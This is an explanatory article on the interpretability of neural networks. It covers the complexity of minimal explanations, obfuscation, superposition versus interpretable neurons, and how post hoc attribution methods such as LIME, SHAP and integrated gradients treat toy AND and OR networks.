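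Only one of these theorems, also proved by Barceló and colleagues, attributes the difficulty to depth itself. The classes in the table cannot separate shallow from deep networks, because the problems are already hard with a few layers. So they used a finer theory, which measures how the difficulty grows when the number of allowed changes is small. Under a restriction on the size of the weights, they showed that finding the minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Unlike the other theorems, this one assumes that the W(Maj)-hierarchy, a hierarchy of problem classes, never collapses, so that each level contains harder problems than the one below.

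### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out fast methods but would not settle how slow the best method must be. For that, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n yes/no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

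In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

2^(n × log log n / √log n)

apart from a constant in the exponent and some smaller factors. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both algorithms can even count the solutions, and both results have computer-checked proofs.

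The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the factor that multiplies n is still about 0.97 for a million variables. The algorithm is far from running in polynomial time, so every entry in the table remains correct. The main text of Barceló and colleagues' paper does not mention ETH.

Any claim about exactly how long an explanation must take has lost its support. Under ETH, finding the largest clique (a group of points that are all connected to each other) takes time exponential in the number of points. Vertex cover is an equivalent problem, because the rooms without guards must have no corridors between them. ETH therefore implied that finding the minimum change for a museum network takes time exponential in the number of rooms, but that argument no longer holds. ETH had also been a reason to believe that finding small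 cliques is hard in the finer theory behind the depth result, but that result assumes its hierarchy directly rather than deriving it from ETH.

The new algorithm probably won't lead to faster explanations for real networks. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is likely true of large networks, because the translation needs extra variables for the network's arithmetic, and there may be so many that trying every input would be quicker.

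### Inscrutability by design

The networks discussed so far are hard to follow by accident. Cryptographers have studied whether someone could make a program unreadable on purpose while still letting anyone inspect and run it. An obfuscator would turn a program into a scrambled version that gives the same outputs.

Ideally, a reader would learn nothing from the scrambled code that they could not learn by running the program on chosen inputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. As vitalik.eth.limo's *Obfuscation* (2026) explains, the proof relies on the fact that anyone who has a program's code can feed it to the program itself. Imagine a program that contains a secret and accepts other programs as input. It tests each one and prints the secret if the input behaves just like itself. Anyone who has the scrambled code can enter it as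 input and get the secret, but someone who can only run the program from outside has no suitable input. This program is contrived, and the theorem leaves open whether an obfuscator could hide everything about some more ordinary programs.

Researchers then turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define it by two conditions. The scrambled program must always give the same output as the original. And if two programs C₀ and C₁ have the same size and the same outputs on every input, no efficient test A may tell their scrambled versions apart:

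|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here Pr is a probability and ε is a number that becomes negligible as the security level rises.

Suppose someone pads the OR network and its equivalent, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), to the same size and scrambles one of them with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). A reader could still predict every output, so perfect fidelity would be easy. But a faithful explanation must also identify which of the two computations the original program used, and no efficient method could recover that. iO hides only the differences between equivalent programs, so it cannot hide the fact that both networks compute OR.

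Does iO exist? Earlier constructions relied on assumptions that their inventors had made up for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain and colleagues showed that four older assumptions are enough:

- a problem about groups with a special kind of map between them, which in practice come from elliptic curves, stays hard;
- nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations in which every equation has a small error (learning with errors, or LWE);
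- the same is true when only a few equations are wrong, but by large amounts;
- there are generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer random-looking string, with each output bit depending on a fixed number of seed bits.

Each has to hold even against attackers who can take 2^(λ^c) steps, for some c above zero, where λ is the security level.

The events of late 2026 affect some of these assumptions more than others. Finding the seed of such a generator is a problem related to 3-SAT, and OpenAI's algorithm applies to it directly. But the algorithm's running time exceeds 2^(n^0.9) for large enough n, so it is too slow to contradict the assumption.

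The security of elliptic curves is in more doubt. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026) reports that most credible guesses point to elliptic curves. According to one unconfirmed rumour, an attack would take 2^(n/3) steps for an n-bit curve. That is still exponential, so larger curves would restore the security. A news item by kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that researchers in Bochum have found an attack that takes less than exponential time. Whether it threatens iO depends on its exact running time.

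LWE fared better that year. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found a quantum attack that is, in theory, much faster against some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. It found no better attack on mainstream systems without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for those systems. The construction by Jain and colleagues uses LWE without the extra structure.

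Even if all four assumptions hold, iO is too slow to use today. Running times for the best-founded schemes grow faster than the tenth power of the security level, which is typically 100 or more. For a level of 100, the tenth power is 10^20. vitalik.eth.limo's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) describes a faster design, but it relies on much less tested assumptions and is still infeasible to run.

So code can probably be open to everyone and still hide how the original program worked, at least in principle. But this doesn't show that ordinary neural networks hide how they work. Trained networks can run many times a second, whereas a program scrambled with iO would be impractically slow. An obfuscator's security also depends on mixing random numbers into the program in a carefully planned way. Training starts from random weights too, but then adjusts them only to reduce error, and no one has proved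 that interpreting the finished weights is as hard as solving LWE.

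## Does training tangle a network, and can it be trained to be clearer?

Training could make a network hard to read as a side effect. Researchers began to suspect this when they studied individual units, or neurons, and found that some responded to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous of these polysemantic neurons, in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, knowing which ones were active isn't enough to tell what the network detected.

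### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network makes room for extra concepts by storing them as overlapping directions. A direction here is a fixed pattern of activity across a layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition in a very small network. It has to squeeze a list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then recover the original:

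h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In a real network, a feature might be a floppy ear or a mention of a particular person. In the toy model, it is a number that is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise random between 0 and 1. Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction for one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily.

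Elhage and colleagues tried this with five features and two numbers in h. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When the features were sparse enough, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more than two.

A little arithmetic shows how the pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap, and an active feature partly activates its neighbours too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Suppose that each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each bias is −0.447 (convenient values, not the trained ones). A fully active feature then adds 1.447 to its own total, 0.447 to each neighbour's total and −1.171 to the other two. The bias cancels the 0.447 and ReLU removes everything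 negative, so the output is exactly right. Two features at once cause trouble:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and detects one that isn't. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of cases. If each is active 10% of the time, the figure is 8%, and at 1% it is 0.1%. When features are rare, the network can store all five and make few mistakes.

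The two numbers in h are hard to interpret separately, because each one changes with at least four of the five features. They are also arbitrary, since rotating the whole pentagon changes both numbers but leaves every output the same. Real neurons are less arbitrary because each has its own ReLU or similar function, so a rotation would change the outputs. Elhage and colleagues think this encourages features to line up with single neurons. But according to the superposition hypothesis, features often don't, because there are too many of them.

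### Why researchers turned to a second model

If a layer is like the pentagon, studying its neurons one by one is a waste of time, and a researcher needs to find the hidden directions first. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* calls uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" to understanding language models. To find the directions, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then study the dictionary, which introduces its own errors.

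That detour is only necessary if real networks are tangled like the toy model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise. The toy features are also independent random numbers, so a network short of room can't merge them into a broader concept, as it could merge a hatchback and a saloon into "car". It can only drop features or overlap them.

### The case that networks are already clean

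In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence, which he had helped produce at OpenAI. He now works at the start-up Goodfire. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, he now says the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share.

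Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

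His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Unlike in superposition, the combination isn't arbitrary, so it makes sense to ask why those things share a neuron.

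The strongest evidence in the essay is an experiment on InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons are now easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict more neurons that mix unrelated concepts in the small versions.

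The tools for inspecting neurons have also improved since the original study, which may explain part of the difference. But the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained, so better tools can't explain all of it.

For language models, he offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Its neurons can be positively or negatively active, and the audit counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

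These percentages depend heavily on judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor who counts weak activity will find more jobs than one who ignores it. The auditor also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. The tools make mistakes too. One gave the *Titanic* neuron an unrelated job because it used only the preceding text, which didn't include the next word, "boat". Cammarata says he included a rough number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

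It is also hard to judge whether two jobs are related, because a person looking for a connection can usually find one, and a V shape is a loose connection. The better test is whether the proposed description predicts what the neuron will do on new inputs. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis, and promised a companion paper with more detail.

### What later tests found

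The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model made of many smaller networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts to process each token (a word or part of a word). Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token, and the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what each neuron does in different contexts. Most had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

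They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
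- The agents wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a rough description of a Colorado neuron would pass. The simulation is a much harder test, and in it the descriptions miss about a quarter of the repairable effect even where they work best.

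Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". It would look polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

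The companion paper's results may depend partly on its choice of model. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the 92.2% figure covers only the experts chosen by the router and omits a shared expert that is always on. When the shared expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model and has announced a separate study to test the 90% figure. testingthewaters (2026) says in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' unpublished architectures.

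### Why a label for every neuron is not an explanation

Well-known researchers also objected to the essay, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was mostly a hunch and that the problems it discusses are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the post gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it didn't much change the overall outlook for interpretability. His team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move towards solving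 specific safety problems and measuring the results.

Cammarata's 90% refers to neurons with a describable job, while Hilton's 0.01% is an estimate of how much people understand about how the whole model works. Both could be roughly right, because a person can know every neuron's job and still be unable to explain a decision the model makes.

In the small example of the OR and XOR networks, the hidden units are identical and only one output weight differs. A complete and accurate list of neuron labels would therefore be the same for both networks, even though they compute different things. Explaining the output also requires knowing the connections and their strengths.

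Knowing the connections may not be enough either. Nothing in the museum network is polysemantic, yet finding its minimum change is NP-complete.

A single decision can also involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The number also rises with size in the three other families of ordinary models (those that don't use mixture-of-experts), though in one of them only 1.4-fold. At one label per second, reading the labels for 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token.

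A researcher could group the neurons or keep only the most important ones for the decision in question, but either simplification brings back the problem of approximation. The 2.9% increase in loss is also an average over many tokens, so there could still be large changes on a few tokens, possibly including the one somebody wants to explain.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron held the fact. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a reader gets a sensible list of topics. That is much better than an unreadable mixture, but it doesn't yet explain how those topics produced the answer. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

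### Training with fewer connections

Since the connections cause much of the remaining difficulty, another approach is to change the training so that the network is easier to read. An early attempt at Anthropic changed only the function inside each neuron, replacing it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. SoLU multiplies each neuron's total by its share in a softmax, a formula that gives most of the weight to the largest totals in the layer. Totals of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, while three totals of 2 all shrink to about 0.67. This favours features that use a single neuron over features spread across several.

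According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, using SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, without reducing performance. But it may have made some other features harder to find, so a higher percentage of readable neurons doesn't prove that the network as a whole is more readable.

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and set most of the weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

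They tested the models on simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other neuron was fixed at its average value. When sparse and ordinary models had the same loss on general text, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller.

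The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark. This description includes the connections between the components, so it explains the model's decision as well as the individual neurons.

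Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. An average gets diluted as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would misjudge the depth of long lists, and it did. Few post hoc explanations are precise enough to predict a mistake like that.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models combined ability and small circuits better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. MIT Technology Review reported that the model was at best about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. The researchers also picked tasks because they were simple, such as handling quotation marks, so their results do not guarantee that a task like giving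 medical advice would have a small circuit.

Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one. That would avoid the loss of ability, but the sparse model would be a kind of surrogate, and somebody would have to check that it was faithful to the ordinary one.

### Prototypes and concepts

A developer who can't make the whole network readable can try to make its last steps readable. Rudin and her co-authors did this for images in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network, ProtoPNet, divides a photograph of a bird into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It compares these lists with stored prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training image. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities. A user can see that the network chose a species because this throat resembled that throat, and the weighted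 sum is the calculation the network used to decide. On 200 species of birds, the network lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

But an ordinary deep network produces the lists of numbers, so the user can see which patches count as similar but not why. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to notice and got the network to match the prototype to patches that looked nothing like it. Saving images with JPEG compression also changed the similarity scores. "This looks like that" accurately describes the final step, but it will mislead a user who assumes that the network judges similarity as people do.

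A concept bottleneck uses words instead of patches. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained networks to predict a list of human-chosen concepts from an image, such as wing colour, and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it, and the answer changes accordingly. The bottleneck graded arthritis in knee X-rays no less accurately than an ordinary network. In identifying birds, an ordinary network was wrong about 17.5% of the time. A bottleneck using 112 attributes was wrong about 20% of the time when both stages were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately.

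Joint training may do better because of a flaw that researchers call leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond what its label describes. Suppose the only concept is "has stripes", and the network gives it a score between 0 and 1. Training could lead the network to give tigers 0.91 and zebras 0.93. The second stage could then use the scores to tell the animals apart perfectly, while a reader would see only that both are probably striped.

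Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that leakage can occur even when the stages are trained separately. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. A second model used only those scores to tell odd digits from even ones. It did better than chance on digits that were neither 4 nor 5, for which the two concepts should have been useless.

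Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of this hidden information, along with the accuracy it provided. The alternative is to give the extra information a separate, visible place. Steerling-8B, a language model released by the start-up Guide Labs in February 2026, does this on a much larger scale than the bird classifiers. It has one pathway for concepts people named in advance, a second for concepts discovered during training, and a third for whatever is left over. A user can see how much of a prediction came through the named concepts, but the leftover part is as hard to interpret as an ordinary network.

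## How do post hoc methods simplify a decision, and what do they leave out?

Few developers train their networks to be readable, so most explanations are post hoc. The main methods all measure how the output changes when the inputs change. They differ in which changes they try and how they condense the results into something a person can read.

The AND and OR networks are useful for checking these methods. Both networks output 1 when both inputs are 1, but changing one input to 0 changes AND's output to 0 and leaves OR's at 1. An explanation of the two decisions should show that difference.

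### Imitating the whole model

A global surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that approximates a complicated model across its whole range of inputs. The analyst collects many inputs, runs the black box f on each, and trains the surrogate g to predict f's outputs instead of the true outcomes. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of those inputs on which g and f agree.

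A decision tree can copy AND exactly with two questions, but a tree small enough to read usually has to leave out part of a larger model. How much this lowers its fidelity depends on which inputs the analyst collected. Suppose a bank's fraud model outputs 1 when at least one of 30 warning signs is present. The surrogate "always output 1" is wrong on only one of more than a billion possible inputs, so its fidelity is almost 100% on inputs drawn evenly from all of them. But that one input is a customer with no warning signs, and presumably most customers have none, so the surrogate would be wrong about most real customers.

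Even perfect fidelity can be misleading. Fitting a linear formula by least squares to all four rows of each small network gives

AND: −0.25 + 0.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2

OR: 0.25 + 0.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2

If any result above 0.5 counts as a yes, the linear formulas for AND and OR reproduce every decision the two networks make. But both formulas give each input a slope of 0.5, which wrongly predicts how much the output falls when one input is switched off at (1, 1). The actual output falls by 1 for AND and by 0 for OR. The formulas differ only in their intercepts, so an explanation that lists only a weight for each feature leaves out the whole difference between the networks.

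A surrogate may also use different features from the model. In Rudin's example, a surrogate uses race to explain a rearrest model that never uses it. Suppose a model predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and that 400 of 500 defendants in one racial group have more than three, compared with 100 of 500 in another. The rule "predict an arrest for members of the first group" then agrees with the model in 800 of 1,000 cases. Its fidelity is 80%, but changing a defendant's recorded race would never change the model's prediction.

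Rudin proposes calling such rules summaries of predictions, or trends, rather than explanations. The race rule is informative as a summary, since the model flags 80% of one group and 20% of the other, but false as an account of what the model does with a defendant's file. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to appeal. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging a different system's approximation of the model. Likewise, a defendant could convince a court that the race rule was indefensible and still have the same risk score.

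### Imitating the model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made the task easier by copying the model only around the decision that needs explaining. Their method, LIME, has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make altered copies of the input by deleting parts at random, and run the model on each copy.
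3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few of the parts.

The fitted model g minimises the weighted error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, D is the distance between them, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. When σ is small, distant copies have almost no weight. The user sees the few parts that remain, each with its slope.

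A simplified explanation can be enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages not used in training. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

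LIME's slopes depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Suppose LIME tries all four versions of (1, 1) and each deletion halves a copy's weight. The slopes are then about 0.67 for both inputs of AND and 0.33 for both inputs of OR. A very wide neighbourhood makes the two networks look the same. Narrowing it moves the slopes towards 1 for AND and 0 for OR, which are the true effects of switching off one input. But a very narrow neighbourhood misses what happens when both inputs change. Slopes of 0 make OR's inputs look irrelevant, and the surrogate then predicts an output of 1 at (0, 0), where the network outputs 0.

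### Dividing the output among the inputs

Another approach divides the output among the features, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The calculation starts from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of every feature. It then switches the features to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the output. That change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

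With (0, 0) as the baseline, there are two orders for each network:

| Order | AND: x1 | AND: x2 | OR: x1 | OR: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In AND, the last input added gets all the credit, and in OR the first one does, but averaging over both orders gives each input 0.5 in both models. The plain average of the inputs, (x1 + x2) / 2, also gives each input 0.5, because each adds 0.5 in either order. All three models therefore have the same explanation, even though losing one input leaves an output of 0 for AND, 1 for OR and 0.5 for the average.

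For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.

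Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on this formula. There are 2ⁿ possible sets, so 20 features already need over a million values of v. A version called Kernel SHAP tries only some of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, as LIME does. For a set of s features, its weight is

(n − 1) / (number of sets of size s × s × (n − s))

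With these weights and every set included, the slopes are exactly the Shapley values. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the black box on both. LIME doesn't require this match, so in the example where each deletion halved the weight, its surrogate for AND gives 0.89 at (1, 1) instead of 1.

Lundberg and Lee also claimed that Shapley values are the only ones of their kind with three desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample. For the product x1 × x2 × x3, always adding the features in the same order gives all the credit to the last one. This method also has the three properties, but the Shapley value gives each feature a third of the credit. To rule the method out, we must also require that interchangeable features get equal credit. The same requirement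 makes the two inputs of AND and OR look alike.

### Following the slope

A network's slope at the input is quicker to compute than thousands of altered copies. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to show which pixels matter to an image classifier. Near an image I₀, they replaced the score for a class with a linear approximation:

score(I) ≈ w · I + b

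Here w contains the slope of the score with respect to each pixel at I₀. A saliency map shows the size of each slope or, for a colour image, the largest size among a pixel's three colour channels. The map leaves out the sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if it became brighter looks the same as one that would lower it.

At (1, 1), the slopes are 1 and 1 for the AND network and 0 and 0 for the OR network, because the slopes of OR's two hidden units cancel. The slopes therefore distinguish the two networks, which the Shapley values don't. But the slopes also give OR's inputs no credit, even though switching both off changes the output from 1 to 0.

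Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a basic defect. Their example is the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit for the output of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

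IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a computer averages the slopes at 20 to 300 points along the line. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), AND's slopes are 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, while OR's are 1 and then 0. Both average 0.5, so OR's inputs regain their credit and the two networks have the same explanation again.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes assign credit differently. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1 because it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give half the credit to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues think that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

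### Changing the decision

A counterfactual explanation doesn't give credit to anything. It describes a small change that would have produced a different decision. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed finding the new input x′ by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

where y is the desired output and d measures the size of the change. The procedure raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y. With yes/no inputs, the smallest such change is the minimum change, which is one input for AND at (1, 1) and two for OR, so this method does tell the networks apart. Since finding it is NP-complete for multilayer networks, a practical search may settle for a change that is merely small.

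Each counterfactual describes only one way to get a different decision. If a lender approves anyone with at least 7 points, an applicant with a steady job (4 points) and an old bank account (1 point) is 2 points short. "You would have been approved with a clean payment record" is true, because that adds 2 points, but it leaves out that owning a home, which adds 3, would also have been enough. It also assumes that the applicant keeps the job. If the applicant cleans up the record but loses the job, the score drops from 5 to 3.

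The methods give these answers for (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline where one is necessary:

| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate for all four rows | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, with each deletion halving the weight | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Slopes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | switch off either input | switch off both inputs |

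All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A user who sees two bars of equal length may not know which one the bars show.

### The choice of baseline

Attribution scores depend on the baseline the input is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the product x1 × x2, which is the same as AND for yes/no inputs. At (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each input half the credit, but the baseline (1, 0) gives it all to x2, because only x2 changes. With (1, 0) as the baseline, both inputs of OR get 0, since OR already outputs 1 there. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them with the scores.

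Many programs use a baseline of all zeros, but zero can be an arbitrary label. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that two equivalent models can get different explanations if one codes women as 0 and the other codes men as 0. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. Integrated gradients multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, which is 0 for a black pixel. The black patches around a panda's eyes therefore get no credit, however much the network relies on them.

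A well-chosen baseline can make an explanation more useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a baseline of the same age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

### Features that go together

SHAP normally replaces the single baseline with an average over many people. For each set S, it keeps the features in S and fills in the others from the data. The conditional version fills them in using only people who match the features in S, while the unconditional version uses everyone. The two versions give different results when features are correlated.

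Take the invented rearrest model again, and a defendant from the first group who has more than three prior offences. Half of all defendants get a prediction of arrest, so v starts at 0.5 with nothing known. Under the conditional version, learning the defendant's race raises it to 0.8, because 80% of that group have more than three priors. Learning the priors raises it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives

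race: (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15

priors: (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35

The unconditional version gives 0 to race and 0.5 to priors, because the model's output doesn't change when race does. But if the analyst chooses the conditional version, SHAP can attribute a prediction to race even though the model never uses it, just as Rudin's surrogate does.

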